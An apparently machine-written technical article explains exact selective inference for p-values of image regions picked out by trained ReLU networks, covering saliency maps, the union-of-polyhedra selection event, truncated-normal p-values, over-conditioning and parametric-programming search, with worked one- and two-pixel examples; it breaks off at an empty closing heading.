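# Exact selective inference for regions and units picked out by ReLU networks

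## The problem of testing a region that the network itself chose

Selective inference is a branch of statistics for testing hypotheses that the data suggested. An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst chose the hypothesis before looking at the data. But analysts often notice a pattern in the data and then test it on the same data. A pattern chosen because it was striking will tend to pass, even if it arose by chance. Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the observed result only with results from data that would have led to the same hypothesis.

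Statisticians developed the approach for linear regression in the 2010s. Since 2020, a group of researchers, mostly in Nagoya and at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, has extended it to neural networks. The hypothesis in this work usually concerns a part of an image that a trained network has marked, such as a suspected tumour in a brain scan. A small p-value should mean that the marked part really differs from the rest of the image, or from healthy tissue.

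### How a network marks a region

Most networks in this literature use ReLU units (rectified linear units). A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs max(0, w·x + b). The unit is on when w·x + b is positive, and its output is then a linear function of its inputs plus a constant. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, arranges these units in layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a grid of numbers recording how strongly some small visual pattern is present at each place.

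A saliency map gives every pixel of the input image a number for how much it contributed to the network's output. There are many recipes for computing one. The standard example here is class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network adds up each feature map f₁, …, f_K over all positions, which leaves one number per map. The score for a class is then a weighted sum of these K numbers, with weights w₁, …, w_K that belong to that class. Since both steps are sums, their order does not matter, and the class score is also the total over all positions (u, v) of

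A(u, v) = w₁f₁(u, v) + … + w_K f_K(u, v).

This grid A is the class activation map. If two feature maps have the values 3 and 1 at some position, and the class weights are 2 and −1, that position contributes 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 to the score. The grid is coarser than the image (13 × 13 in Zhou and colleagues' adaptation of AlexNet, an early image classifier), so the last step is to enlarge it to the size of the image. The map splits the class score exactly among positions in the last layer, but it locates the responsible pixels only roughly because each position depends on a whole patch of the image.

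A map of graded values is not yet a hypothesis. To get one, Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, keep the pixels whose saliency reaches a fixed threshold τ:

M = {i : Aᵢ(x) ≥ τ}.

This set M is the salient region. Zhou and colleagues also thresholded their maps, but at 20% of each map's largest value, so the threshold varied from image to image. Segmentation networks produce a region more directly, since they label each pixel as object or background.

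### The noise model and the hypotheses

Write an image of n pixels as a vector x of n brightness values. Duy, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2022), in *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural Network-based Image Segmentation by Selective Inference*, treat x as one draw of a random vector

X = s + ε, with ε ~ N(0, Σ).

Here s is the signal, the unknown true brightness of each pixel, and ε is Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ. The analyst has to know Σ or estimate it from separate data. Duy and colleagues point out that only the noise is assumed to be Gaussian. The brightness values in s can follow any distribution across the image.

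The network is trained before the test begins, and its weights stay fixed. All the randomness comes from ε, so "repeating the experiment" means taking the same picture again with fresh noise and passing it through the same network. How the network was trained does not matter, provided that the training did not use the image under test. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to clusters in gene-expression data and states this restriction explicitly. If the analyst trains the network on the target data, the training becomes part of the selection, and the paper's theory does not cover it.

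A null hypothesis here is a statement that the signal s contains no effect, for example that the marked region is on average as bright as the rest of the image. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as far from zero as the observed one. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a chosen level α, usually 0.05. The false positive rate is how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis, and a valid test keeps this rate at or below α. Power is how often the test rejects a false null hypothesis. Both are needed to judge a test, because one that never rejects has a false positive rate of zero but no power.

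The test statistic is usually a difference between two averages, which can be written as ηᵀX, where the vector η (the test direction) holds the weight of each pixel. *si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software package for these tests, gives three comparisons in this form. In the table, the region has m of the n pixels, its neighbourhood has k pixels, and the noise is independent across pixels, with variance σ² in each.

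| Region compared with | Test direction η | Variance of ηᵀX for a fixed region |
|---|---|---|
| the background (all other pixels) | 1/m in the region, −1/(n − m) elsewhere | σ²(1/m + 1/(n − m)) |
| its neighbourhood | 1/m in the region, −1/k in the neighbourhood, 0 elsewhere | σ²(1/m + 1/k) |
| the same pixels of a reference image | 1/m in the region of the observed image, −1/m at the same pixels of the reference | 2σ²/m |

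Duy and colleagues use the background comparison for segmentation, and *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) applies it to regions from CAM and Grad-CAM, a gradient-based relative of CAM. The weakness of the background comparison is that parts of an image can differ for uninteresting reasons. If one side of a photograph lies in shadow, almost any region on the other side is brighter than the background. The neighbourhood comparison is less affected by such differences, and the analyst can define the neighbourhood freely, for instance as all pixels within a certain distance of the region.

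Miwa and colleagues compare the image with a reference image, in their case the brain scan of a person known to be healthy. The reference has its own signal s′ and independent noise. This brings the test closer to the medical question, but it relies on the two images matching pixel by pixel. Healthy brains differ in shape, and where the pixels do not line up, the null hypothesis can be false for reasons unrelated to disease.

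With a reference image, "no difference" can also mean two things. The mean null is that the average signal over the region is the same in both images. The global null is that the signals agree at every pixel of the region, so sᵢ = s′ᵢ for all i in M. The global null is stronger. For example, suppose a region has two pixels, with signals 1 and −1 in the observed image and 0 and 0 in the reference. Both averages are 0, so the mean null is true, but the global null is false because the signals differ at both pixels. The difference of averages in the last row of the table tests the mean null. To test the global null, Miwa and colleagues square each pixel's difference, divide it by 2σ², sum the results over the region and take the square root. If the region is fixed in advance and the global null is true, this statistic follows a χ distribution with m degrees of freedom. It can detect differences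 that cancel in the average, but a rejection doesn't show which pixels differ or in which direction.

All of these hypotheses are about the brightness of pixels, not the network. Suppose a classifier relies on a patch of striped texture and the saliency map marks the patch correctly. If the stripes have the same average brightness as the rest of the image, the null hypothesis of the background comparison is true, and a good test will usually fail to reject it. Miwa and colleagues present their p-value as a measure of how reliable a salient region is. That reading is fair when the object of interest differs in brightness from its surroundings, as a tumour often does in a scan, but it is harder to defend for saliency maps in general.

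### Why the ordinary p-value fails

If someone had drawn the region before seeing the image, the rest would be routine. The vector η would be a constant, ηᵀX would follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ηᵀΣη under the null hypothesis, and the p-value would be

p = 2(1 − Φ(|ηᵀx| / √(ηᵀΣη))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the naive p-value. It is wrong for a region that came from the network, because the network computed the region from x, and the formula then uses x a second time to test it. Statisticians call this double use of the data "double dipping".

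Duy and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a pure-noise image, in which every pixel has the same true brightness. A trained convolutional network nevertheless divided the image into "object" and "background", and the two regions had visibly different brightness histograms. They report a naive p-value of 0 for this difference and a selective p-value of 0.49.

A simpler selection rule lets us calculate the size of the effect by hand. Suppose a 14 × 14 image consists of 196 independent normal noise values with mean 0 and variance 1, and we mark every pixel above zero. About 98 pixels end up on each side. A standard normal variable averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 when it is positive, so the marked pixels average about 0.80, the others about −0.80, and the gap is about 1.60. The naive standard error of that gap is √(1/98 + 1/98) ≈ 0.14. The gap is therefore about eleven standard errors wide, and the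 naive p-value is below 10⁻²⁸, although nearly every noise image would produce a gap of about this size. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels before it selects a region, so the region includes some dark pixels along with the bright ones and the gap will generally be smaller. Tanizaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) had already described the problem for older segmentation algorithms in *Computing Valid p-values for Image Segmentation by Selective Inference*, where they called it "segmentation bias".

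Comparing the observed image with a reference image reduces the bias but does not remove it. In the same example, the reference was not used to choose the region, so its pixels there average about 0, while those of the observed image still average 0.80. The gap is half as large as before, but it is still between five and six standard errors, which looks like overwhelming evidence.

### Conditioning on the choice

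The remedy is to condition on the choice. Imagine generating a great many noise images, passing each through the network, and throwing away every image for which the network marks a different region from the observed one. The images that remain make up the selection event. They all went through the same filter as the observed image, so they tend to have large gaps as well. The selective p-value is the share of them whose gap is at least as large as the observed one. In the example of Duy and colleagues roughly half of them have such a gap, which is why the p-value comes out at 0.49 (the exact calculation also holds fixed the part of the image that does not affect the test statistic). When the null hypothesis is true, a selective p-value satisfies

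P(p ≤ α | the network marks M) = α,

and since this holds for each region M that the network might mark, the false positive rate is also α over all of them together.

A hypothesis about a region chosen using random data is still a proper hypothesis, because the parameters are fixed and only the choice among them is random. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016) made this argument in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* for regression, where the meaning of a coefficient changes with the set of variables in the model. It applies directly to images, since an image of n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions, each with a fixed but unknown average signal, and the data only determine which average the analyst tests.

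Nobody computes the selective p-value by simulating images and discarding those that give a different region, because there are 2ⁿ possible regions. For a 14 × 14 image that is 2¹⁹⁶ ≈ 10⁵⁹, and a simulation might never produce the observed region a second time. Lee and colleagues avoided simulation by deriving the conditional distribution in closed form for the lasso, a regression method that selects variables by setting many coefficients to exactly zero. Tanizaki and colleagues applied this approach to image segmentation by thresholding and graph cuts. Duy and colleagues extended it to segmentation by neural networks, in a preprint of October 2020 that became a NeurIPS paper in 2022. At ICLR in 2023, Miwa and colleagues extended it to salient regions and generalised it from a network's output to any of its internal nodes. Katsuoka and colleagues released general software for trained models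 in the common ONNX file format in January 2025. In September 2026, Mizui and colleagues extended the method to clusters that an algorithm finds in a network's latent space, the short internal code into which the network compresses its input. Ichiro Takeuchi is an author of all these papers except the one on the lasso, so much of the evidence for the method on neural networks comes from the group that developed it.

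## Why the selection event is a union of polyhedra, and how an exact p-value follows

Lee and colleagues could derive a closed form for the lasso because linear inequalities describe its selection event. They also describe the selection event of a ReLU network, so that event is a union of polyhedra (sets with flat sides). From this, the conditional distribution of the test statistic follows in a few lines of algebra.

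### What a fixed activation pattern implies

A unit's pre-activation is the input to its ReLU. In the first layer, every pre-activation is an affine function of the image, meaning a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. If we fix the activation pattern, meaning which units are on and which are off, each first-layer unit puts one linear inequality on the image. Its pre-activation must be at least zero if the unit is on, and below zero if it is off.

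Fixing the pattern also makes the output of the layer affine. Write the pre-activations of the first layer as W₁x + d₁, and let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The layer outputs D(W₁x + d₁), so the pre-activations of the second layer are

W₂D(W₁x + d₁) + d₂,

which is again affine in x. The second layer therefore adds linear inequalities on the image too, and the argument repeats layer by layer. A network with H ReLU units gives H inequalities, and the images that satisfy all of them form the activation region of that pattern. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of a few neighbouring numbers, also fit this scheme. Duy and colleagues point out that "the first of these three numbers is the largest" is just a pair of linear inequalities.

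Within one activation region, the feature maps are affine in x. CAM adds them with fixed weights and enlarges the result by interpolation. Both steps are linear, so the saliency of pixel i is αᵢᵀx + βᵢ, where αᵢ and βᵢ depend on the image only through its activation pattern. Pixel i is in the salient region if αᵢᵀx + βᵢ ≥ τ and outside it if αᵢᵀx + βᵢ < τ, which adds one linear inequality per pixel. The images that have a given activation pattern and for which the network marks exactly M therefore form a polyhedron defined by H + n inequalities. Segmentation works the same way. If the last layer labels a pixel "object" when its sigmoid output is at least 0.5, this means its pre-activation, which is also affine in x, is at least zero.

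CAM also needs a class, since each class has its own weights. If the analyst names the class in advance, this adds no inequalities. If the class is the one the network predicts, the weights also depend on the image. Miwa and colleagues leave the choice of class open, but the same reasoning covers a predicted class. Within an activation region each class score is affine in x, so the condition that class c scores at least as high as every other class is a set of linear inequalities in x. With ten classes this adds nine inequalities, and the union below has to run over the predicted classes as well as the patterns.

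Different patterns can lead to the same region, and the analyst is interested only in the region. The selection event is therefore

{x : M(x) = M} = ⋃ᵣ {x : x has pattern r and the network marks M},

where M(x) is the region that the network marks in image x. There are at most 2ᴴ patterns, so this is a finite union of polyhedra.

A toy case shows why one polyhedron is not enough. Suppose an image has a single pixel x, and the network has hidden units max(0, x), max(0, −x) and max(0, x − 2). Let the saliency be the sum of the three units, and let τ = 1. The network marks the pixel when x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1. This set is not a polyhedron because it has a gap between −1 and 1, and polyhedra are convex. The activation patterns divide it into three pieces: x ≤ −1, 1 ≤ x < 2, and x ≥ 2.

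The lasso, which fits a regression by least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, has a similar structure. If we fix the set of selected variables and the sign of each coefficient, the coefficients become affine functions of the data. Each coefficient must have its assumed sign, and each excluded variable must be too weakly correlated with the residuals to enter. Lee and colleagues showed that these conditions define a single polyhedron. If we fix only the selected variables, the event is a union of polyhedra, one for each combination of signs. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) gives the general method for any polyhedral selection event and applies it to procedures that add variables one at a time.

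Sign combinations in the lasso thus correspond to activation patterns in a network, but are far fewer. Five selected variables have at most 2⁵ = 32 sign combinations, while 1,000 hidden units have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ activation patterns. An analyst may also want to report the sign of a coefficient, whereas someone asking about a tumour usually has no interest in the states of the hidden units.

### From the space of images to one line

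The test direction η depends on the image only through the region M, so conditioning on M fixes η. For this fixed η, T = ηᵀX is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, and without the restriction to the selection event it would be Gaussian with mean ηᵀs and variance v = ηᵀΣη. The restriction is hard to account for directly because the probability that X falls in each polyhedron depends on the whole unknown signal s, and the null hypothesis fixes only ηᵀs.

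The solution is to split the image into a part that carries the test statistic and a remainder that is independent of it:

X = cT + q(X), where c = Ση/(ηᵀΣη) and q(X) = (I − cηᵀ)X.

The covariance between the remainder and the statistic is

(I − cηᵀ)Ση = Ση − c(ηᵀΣη) = Ση − Ση = 0.

Gaussian variables that are jointly normal and uncorrelated are independent, so q(X) contains no information about the noise in T. We can then condition on q(X) as well, holding it at its observed value a. The only images left are those on the search line

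x(z) = a + bz, with b = c,

where z is the value of the test statistic. The observed image is the point z = z_obs.

When a region of m pixels is compared with the background and the noise is independent with equal variance, b is (n − m)/n at each pixel in the region and −m/n at all the others. Increasing z by 1 moves the image along the line by b, which brightens the region and darkens the background. The difference between their averages grows by exactly 1, while the differences between pixels within the region, and within the background, do not change. When the comparison is with a reference image, the line runs through pairs of images. Increasing z by 1 then brightens the region by a half in the observed image and darkens the same pixels by a half in the reference. Only the observed image passes through the network.

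On the line, the polyhedra reduce to intervals. Write one of the inequalities as θᵀx ≤ ψ. Substituting x = a + bz gives

(θᵀb)z ≤ ψ − θᵀa.

This is an upper limit on z if θᵀb is positive and a lower limit if θᵀb is negative. If θᵀb is zero, the inequality holds either everywhere on the line or nowhere. A polyhedron therefore meets the line in the interval between its largest lower limit and its smallest upper limit, or not at all. The truncation region Z, the set of all z for which the network marks M in x(z), is a union of finitely many such intervals. Finding them requires searching only along the line, not through the n-dimensional space of images.

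### The truncated normal distribution and the p-value

Under the null hypothesis ηᵀs = 0, T has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. Conditioning on q(X) does not change this, because the two are independent. Conditioning on the selection then removes all values outside Z. What is left is a truncated normal distribution: the usual bell curve, cut off outside Z and rescaled so that its total area is 1. The selective p-value is

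p = P(|T| ≥ |z_obs| given that T lies in Z).

The denominator of the p-value is the sum of the normal probabilities Φ(u/√v) − Φ(l/√v) over all intervals [l, u] of Z. The numerator is the same sum over only the parts of Z at least as far from zero as z_obs. If the network would mark M at every point of the line, the denominator is 1 and the formula gives the naive p-value.

In the one-pixel example, suppose the noise has variance 1, the null hypothesis is that the true brightness is 0, and we observe x = 2.5. With one pixel there is no remainder, and the search line is the whole number line. The naive p-value is the probability of a value beyond ±2.5, which is 0.0124. But the network marks the pixel only when its value is beyond ±1, which happens with probability 0.317 under the null hypothesis. The selective p-value is therefore 0.0124/0.317 ≈ 0.039, about three times the naive value but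 still below 0.05.

### Why the p-value is uniform under the null hypothesis

The selective p-value is valid at every level α if it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis. The proof of this uniformity goes back to Lee and colleagues. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) state it for any selection algorithm with a discrete output in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*. The proof has two steps.

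First consider only images with the same region M and the same remainder q(X) = a. Among these, T follows a known continuous distribution, the normal truncated to Z. The p-value is the share of this distribution that lies at least as far from zero as T does. It is at or below 0.05 exactly when T is among the most extreme 5% of outcomes, which happens 5% of the time. The same holds for any α, so

P(p ≤ α | M, q(X) = a) = α.

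The second step is to average over the remainder:

P(p ≤ α | M) = ∫ P(p ≤ α | M, q(X) = a) dF(a) = ∫ α dF(a) = α,

where F is the distribution of q(X) among images for which the network marks M. We do not know F, because it depends on the unknown signal. But the quantity being averaged is α on every line, so the average is α whatever F is. This is why conditioning on the remainder does no harm to validity. The result holds for an image of any size, with no appeal to large samples, and this is the sense in which statisticians call the test exact.

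Guaranteeing the right error rate on every single line may still reduce precision. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, note that this is a stronger requirement than guaranteeing the rate for the selection event as a whole. They cite an example in which the weaker requirement leads to much shorter confidence intervals. However, the calculation then involves a truncated normal distribution in n dimensions, where n is 196 for a 14 × 14 image.

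### The chi version for the global null

The global null, under which the observed and reference signals agree at every pixel of the region, needs a different line because its test statistic is a length rather than a weighted sum. Miwa and colleagues stack the two images into one vector of 2n values and project it onto the differences between the images at the m pixels of M. The length of this projection divided by σ is the statistic T given earlier.

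The test then conditions on the direction of the projection and on everything orthogonal to it. The direction gives the relative sizes and signs of the pixel differences, for instance that the first is twice as large as the second and has the opposite sign. Changing z scales all the differences by the same factor. Since z is a length, it cannot be negative, so the search line is a half-line starting at z = 0, where the two images agree throughout the region.

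If the global null is true and all pixels have independent noise with the same variance, the projection is equally likely to point in any direction within its m-dimensional space. Its length is then independent of its direction and of the rest of the data. T follows a χ distribution with m degrees of freedom truncated to Z, so its density on Z is proportional to zᵐ⁻¹exp(−z²/2). The p-value is the share of this truncated distribution at or above z_obs. Only large values count as evidence against the null, because differences in either direction make the statistic larger. The proof that the p-value is uniform under the null is the same as before, with the direction and the orthogonal part in place of q(X).

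### The cost of conditioning on one activation pattern

A much simpler way to get a valid test is to condition on both the selected region and the complete activation pattern of the observed image. The conditioning event is then one polyhedron, the truncation region is one interval, and a single pass through the network provides all the inequalities. Duy and colleagues describe this as their first idea and call it over-conditioning.

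The test remains valid for the same reason it does when we condition on q(X). If the false positive rate is α within each activation region, it is also α on average over all the regions that yield M. Lee and colleagues used this argument to justify conditioning on signs in the lasso.

Over-conditioning reduces the test's power. In the one-pixel example, the observed value 2.5 lies in the piece x ≥ 2, so the over-conditioned test compares it only with other values above 2. Under the null hypothesis, 27% of those are at least 2.5, so the p-value is 0.27 instead of 0.039. The cutoff at 2 comes from the third hidden unit, which switches on there but doesn't affect whether the network marks the pixel.

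In this example, the over-conditioned test also rejects the null hypothesis for some values of x but not for larger values that are stronger evidence against it. At the 5% level, it rejects when x is between about 1.89 and 2, because those values are extreme within the piece from 1 to 2, but it doesn't reject when x is between 2 and 3.05. If the true brightness is 3, the over-conditioned test rejects in 52% of the cases in which the network marks the pixel, while the test that uses the full truncation region rejects in 74%. Both tests reject in 5% of these cases when the true brightness is 0.

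The problem gets worse as the interval gets shorter. Within a very short interval the normal curve is almost flat, whatever its mean. The p-value then depends on where z_obs falls between the two ends, and its distribution is close to uniform even when the null hypothesis is false, so the power drops towards α. Adding hidden units can only divide the line more finely, which makes larger networks more prone to this loss of power.

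For the lasso, Lee and colleagues found that conditioning on the signs as well as the selected variables made almost no difference when the signal was strong, but gave very wide intervals when it was weak. A strong effect largely determines the sign of its coefficient, so fixing the sign excludes little. It does not determine the states of hundreds of hidden units in the same way, so there is good reason to expect over-conditioning to do more harm in networks, even for regions with a clear effect.

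### How long conditional confidence intervals can be

A confidence interval gives a range for the size of the difference, which a p-value does not. The interval contains every value of ηᵀs that the selective test would not reject at level α. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that these intervals depend heavily on the shape of the truncation region.

If the truncation region Z is bounded on at least one side, the expected length of the confidence interval is infinite. Suppose Z has an upper limit and the observed value falls just below it. The true mean could be just below the limit, but it could also be far above it, because truncation would then concentrate the probability near the limit. The interval has to include all these means. Its length grows like 1 divided by the distance from the observed value to the limit, and observations close to the limit are common enough to make the average length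 infinite.

If the truncation region extends to infinity on both sides, the length of the confidence interval is at most the length of the ordinary interval plus the distance between the two unbounded pieces. In the one-pixel example, one piece ends at −1 and the other starts at 1, so a 95% interval is at most 3.92 + 2 = 5.92 long. Conditioning on the activation pattern removes this guarantee, since each of the three pieces is bounded on at least one side.

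For the lasso, Kivaranovic and Leeb showed that intervals conditional on both the selected variables and their signs always have infinite expected length. Conditioning on the variables alone sometimes makes it finite, but in their simulations with 100 observations it was typically still infinite unless the lasso selected almost all or almost none of the variables. They also showed that long intervals are not extremely rare. When the truncation region is bounded, the upper percentiles of the length grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the percentile written as a fraction. At that rate, the 99.9th percentile is roughly ten times the 99th.

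These results also hold for any selection event that is a finite union of polyhedra, which includes the salient regions of ReLU networks. Whether the truncation region is bounded depends on the network. M remains selected at both ends of the line only if the network marks the same pixels when they are extremely bright relative to the background and when they are extremely dark. A network that detects bright tumours is unlikely to do this, so infinite expected length is probably common.

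The p-value is still valid when the average interval length is infinite, and most intervals may still be of reasonable length. For a normal variable truncated to within three standard deviations of zero, Lee and colleagues found that a 90% interval was about as long as the unadjusted one when the observation was at least roughly half a standard deviation from either limit. But an analyst who wants to know how much brighter a region is, and not just whether it is brighter, may get some intervals that are too wide to be informative.

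### What the word "exact" rests on

The proof assumes Gaussian noise with known covariance, network weights that do not depend on the image under test, and a threshold that the analyst fixed beforehand.

The proof uses Gaussian noise to make T normal and to conclude that the remainder, which is uncorrelated with T, is also independent of it. Under other noise distributions, the average over a large region may still be close to normal, but the selective p-value can still be inaccurate. It is a ratio of two probabilities, and both can be small when the truncation region lies far from zero, so a tiny absolute error in the tails can become a large relative error in the p-value. Duy and colleagues used simulations to check the false positive rate under several non-Gaussian distributions. In regression, *Post-selection inference in generalized linear models via parametric programming* (Shen, Gregory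 and Huang, 2026) handles yes-or-no outcomes and counts by treating a transformed version of the data as if it were Gaussian. The justification is asymptotic, so it gives no exact guarantee for a finite sample.

The covariance matrix affects both the width of the normal curve and the direction of the search line. If the noise is independent with equal variance σ², then b = η/‖η‖², which does not involve σ, so a wrong value of σ makes the normal curve too narrow or too wide but leaves the truncation region unchanged. Underestimating σ will usually make p-values too small. The analyst cannot estimate σ from the image alone, because the image provides n brightness values for n + 1 unknowns, the n signals and σ. The analyst needs separate data or an assumption about the signal, for instance that a certain area is uniform.

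Ignoring correlation between pixels can cause larger errors. Suppose the noise at any two pixels of the same image has a correlation of just 0.05, and we compare a region of 100 pixels with an independent reference image. The variance of the difference is then 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times the value given by the formula for independent noise. Even for a region chosen in advance, a test at the 5% level would reject about 42% of true null hypotheses. Conditioning on the selection does not correct this. The wrong covariance also gives the wrong search line, and the remainder is no longer independent of T.

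The weights have to come from other data because the geometric argument treats W₁, W₂ and the rest as constants. If they depend on the image, the polyhedra computed from the final weights describe the wrong selection event. They are also wrong if the analyst runs five trained networks on the image and keeps the one with the most convincing map.

The fixed threshold is the easiest of these assumptions to break without noticing. Suppose an analyst tries five values of τ, computes a selective p-value for each region, and reports the smallest. The smallest is not a valid p-value, even though each of the five is. If all the null hypotheses were true and the p-values were independent, the smallest would fall below 0.05 with probability 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. Regions from neighbouring thresholds overlap, so the real probability will generally be lower, but it can still be well above 5%. Multiplying the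 smallest p-value by five makes it valid but conservative.

The threshold τ can depend on the image if it follows a definite rule and the selection event includes that rule. For example, Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 20% of the largest value. Within an activation region, "pixel j has the largest saliency" and "pixel i has at least 20% of the saliency of pixel j" are both linear inequalities, so the selection event is still a union of polyhedra. In regression, Katsuoka and colleagues also include the choice of the lasso penalty by cross-validation in the selection event, which leads to polynomial inequalities of degree twelve when the data are split into three parts. An analyst who adjusts τ until the region "looks right" can't condition on the selection event, because there is no rule to define it.

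## Computing the p-value by following one line through the network

A single run of the network on the observed image gives everything in the p-value formula except the truncation region Z. Z depends on what the network would mark at infinitely many points of the search line. Parametric programming makes this a finite calculation. The line crosses the network's polyhedra one after another, and within each of them the marked region stays the same, so one run of the network covers a whole interval of z values. In the form that Katsuoka and colleagues give, the procedure is:

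1. Run the network on the observed image, record the region M, and compute a, b and z_obs.
2. Start at the lower end, z = z_min, of a chosen search range.
3. Run the network on x(z). Find the interval around z on which no unit switches and no pixel's saliency crosses τ.
4. If the network marks M on this interval, add the interval to Z.
5. Move to a point just past the upper end of the interval and return to step 3. Stop on reaching z_max.
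6. Compute the p-value from the normal distribution truncated to Z.

The loop always ends because there are finitely many polyhedra and the search never returns to one it has left, since a straight line meets a convex set in at most one interval. The search also skips every polyhedron that the line misses, which is almost all of them in a large network.

### A network with two pixels

A network with two input pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Let its saliency values be

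A₁ = ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(−x₁) and A₂ = ReLU(x₂),

where ReLU(u) = max(0, u). The noise in the two pixels is independent with variance 1, the threshold is τ = 1, and the observed image is x = (2.4, 0.3). The saliency values are then 2.4 and 0.3, so the network marks only pixel 1 and M = {1}. The null hypothesis is that the true brightness of pixel 1 is zero.

Three hidden units have 2³ = 8 possible activation patterns. Four of them would need x₁ and −x₁ to be both positive or both negative, which is impossible (at x₁ = 0 the network doesn't mark pixel 1 anyway). Each of the other four patterns contributes one polyhedron to the selection event:

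| ReLU(x₁) | ReLU(−x₁) | ReLU(x₂) | Images for which the network marks only pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | on | x₁ ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ < 1 |
| on | off | off | x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ < 0 |
| off | on | on | x₁ ≤ −0.5 and 0 ≤ x₂ < 1 |
| off | on | off | x₁ ≤ −0.5 and x₂ < 0 |

A dark pixel 1 needs to reach only −0.5, because the network gives ReLU(−x₁) a weight of 2.

The test direction is η = (1, 0), so z is the brightness of pixel 1 and z_obs = 2.4. Since the noise is independent, b = (1, 0) and a = (0, 0.3), which makes the search line x(z) = (z, 0.3). The line passes through the two polyhedra that contain images with x₂ = 0.3 and misses the two with x₂ < 0.

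### From one breakpoint to the next

A breakpoint is a value of z at which one of the inequalities that hold at the current point stops holding. Duy and colleagues give a formula for the next one. Running the network at z_t yields a system of inequalities Θx ≤ ψ, with one row for each hidden unit and one for each pixel. The next breakpoint is

z_{t+1} = min (ψₖ − (Θa)ₖ) / (Θb)ₖ, over all rows k with (Θb)ₖ > 0.

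Each ratio is the value of z at which inequality k fails as z increases, and the smallest ratio comes first.

In the example, suppose the search starts at z = −20. The first hidden unit is off, the other two are on, and A₁ = −2x₁ = 40. The inequalities are:

- x₁ ≤ 0, because ReLU(x₁) is off
- x₁ ≤ 0, because ReLU(−x₁) is on
- −x₂ ≤ 0, because ReLU(x₂) is on
- 2x₁ ≤ −1, because the network marks pixel 1
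- x₂ ≤ 1, because the network does not mark pixel 2

The five values of (Θb)ₖ are 1, 1, 0, 2 and 0, so only the first, second and fourth rows matter. Their ratios are 0/1, 0/1 and −1/2. The smallest is −0.5, which is where A₁ falls to the threshold. Three more runs complete the search up to z = 20:

| Run at z = | A₁ | Interval | Marked region | Part of Z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2z | −20 to −0.5 | {1} | yes |
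| just past −0.5 | −2z | −0.5 to 0 | none | no |
| just past 0 | z | 0 to 1 | none | no |
| just past 1 | z | 1 to 20 | {1} | yes |

The truncation region Z is therefore z ≤ −0.5 or z ≥ 1, apart from the cut at ±20. Including or excluding the endpoints makes no difference, because a single point has probability zero.

An analyst could also run the network on a grid of z values and see where the marked region changes. With a spacing of 0.01, this takes 4,001 runs instead of four and still leaves each end of Z uncertain by up to 0.01. In a larger network, the grid could miss short intervals.

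### Three p-values for the same image

Under the null hypothesis, T has a standard normal distribution. The probability that T is at least 2.4 from zero is 0.0164, half of it on each side. The probability that T falls in Z is 0.3085 (for z ≤ −0.5) + 0.1587 (for z ≥ 1) = 0.4672.

| Test | Comparison values | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive | all z | 0.0164 | 0.016 |
| over-conditioned | z ≥ 1 | 0.0082 / 0.1587 | 0.052 |
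| selective | z ≤ −0.5 or z ≥ 1 | 0.0164 / 0.4672 | 0.035 |

At the 5% level, the naive and selective tests reject the null hypothesis and the over-conditioned test does not. The naive rejection is weak evidence because that test is not valid. When the null hypothesis is true and the network marks only pixel 1, the naive test rejects in 0.05/0.4672 ≈ 11% of cases. The other two tests are valid, and they disagree because the over-conditioned test leaves out the part of Z below −0.5.

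The two tests disagree only over narrow ranges of x₁. On the positive side, the selective test rejects from 2.27 upwards and the over-conditioned test from 2.41. On the negative side, the selective test rejects from −2.27 downwards and the over-conditioned test from −2.16. If the true brightness is 3, the selective test rejects in 79% of the cases in which the network marks only pixel 1, and the over-conditioned test in 74%. If the true brightness is −3, the selective test rejects in 77% of such cases and the over-conditioned test in 80%. So over-conditioning can slightly increase power when the truncation region is lopsided and has only two pieces.

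Over-conditioning does much more harm when extra breakpoints lie close to the observed value, as in the one-pixel example. Suppose the noise in the two pixels has a correlation of 0.5 and everything else stays the same. Then b = (1, 0.5) and a = (0, −0.9), so the search line is x(z) = (z, 0.5z − 0.9), and pixel 2 brightens half as fast as pixel 1. ReLU(x₂) now switches on at z = 1.8. At z = 3.8, A₂ reaches the threshold, and beyond that the network marks both pixels. The truncation region becomes z ≤ −0.5 or 1 ≤ z < 3.8, and the selective p-value is still 0.035. But the over-conditioned test compares 2.4 only with values between 1.8 and 3.8, and its p-value rises from 0.052 to 0.23, mostly because of the breakpoint at 1.8.

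### Where the method came from

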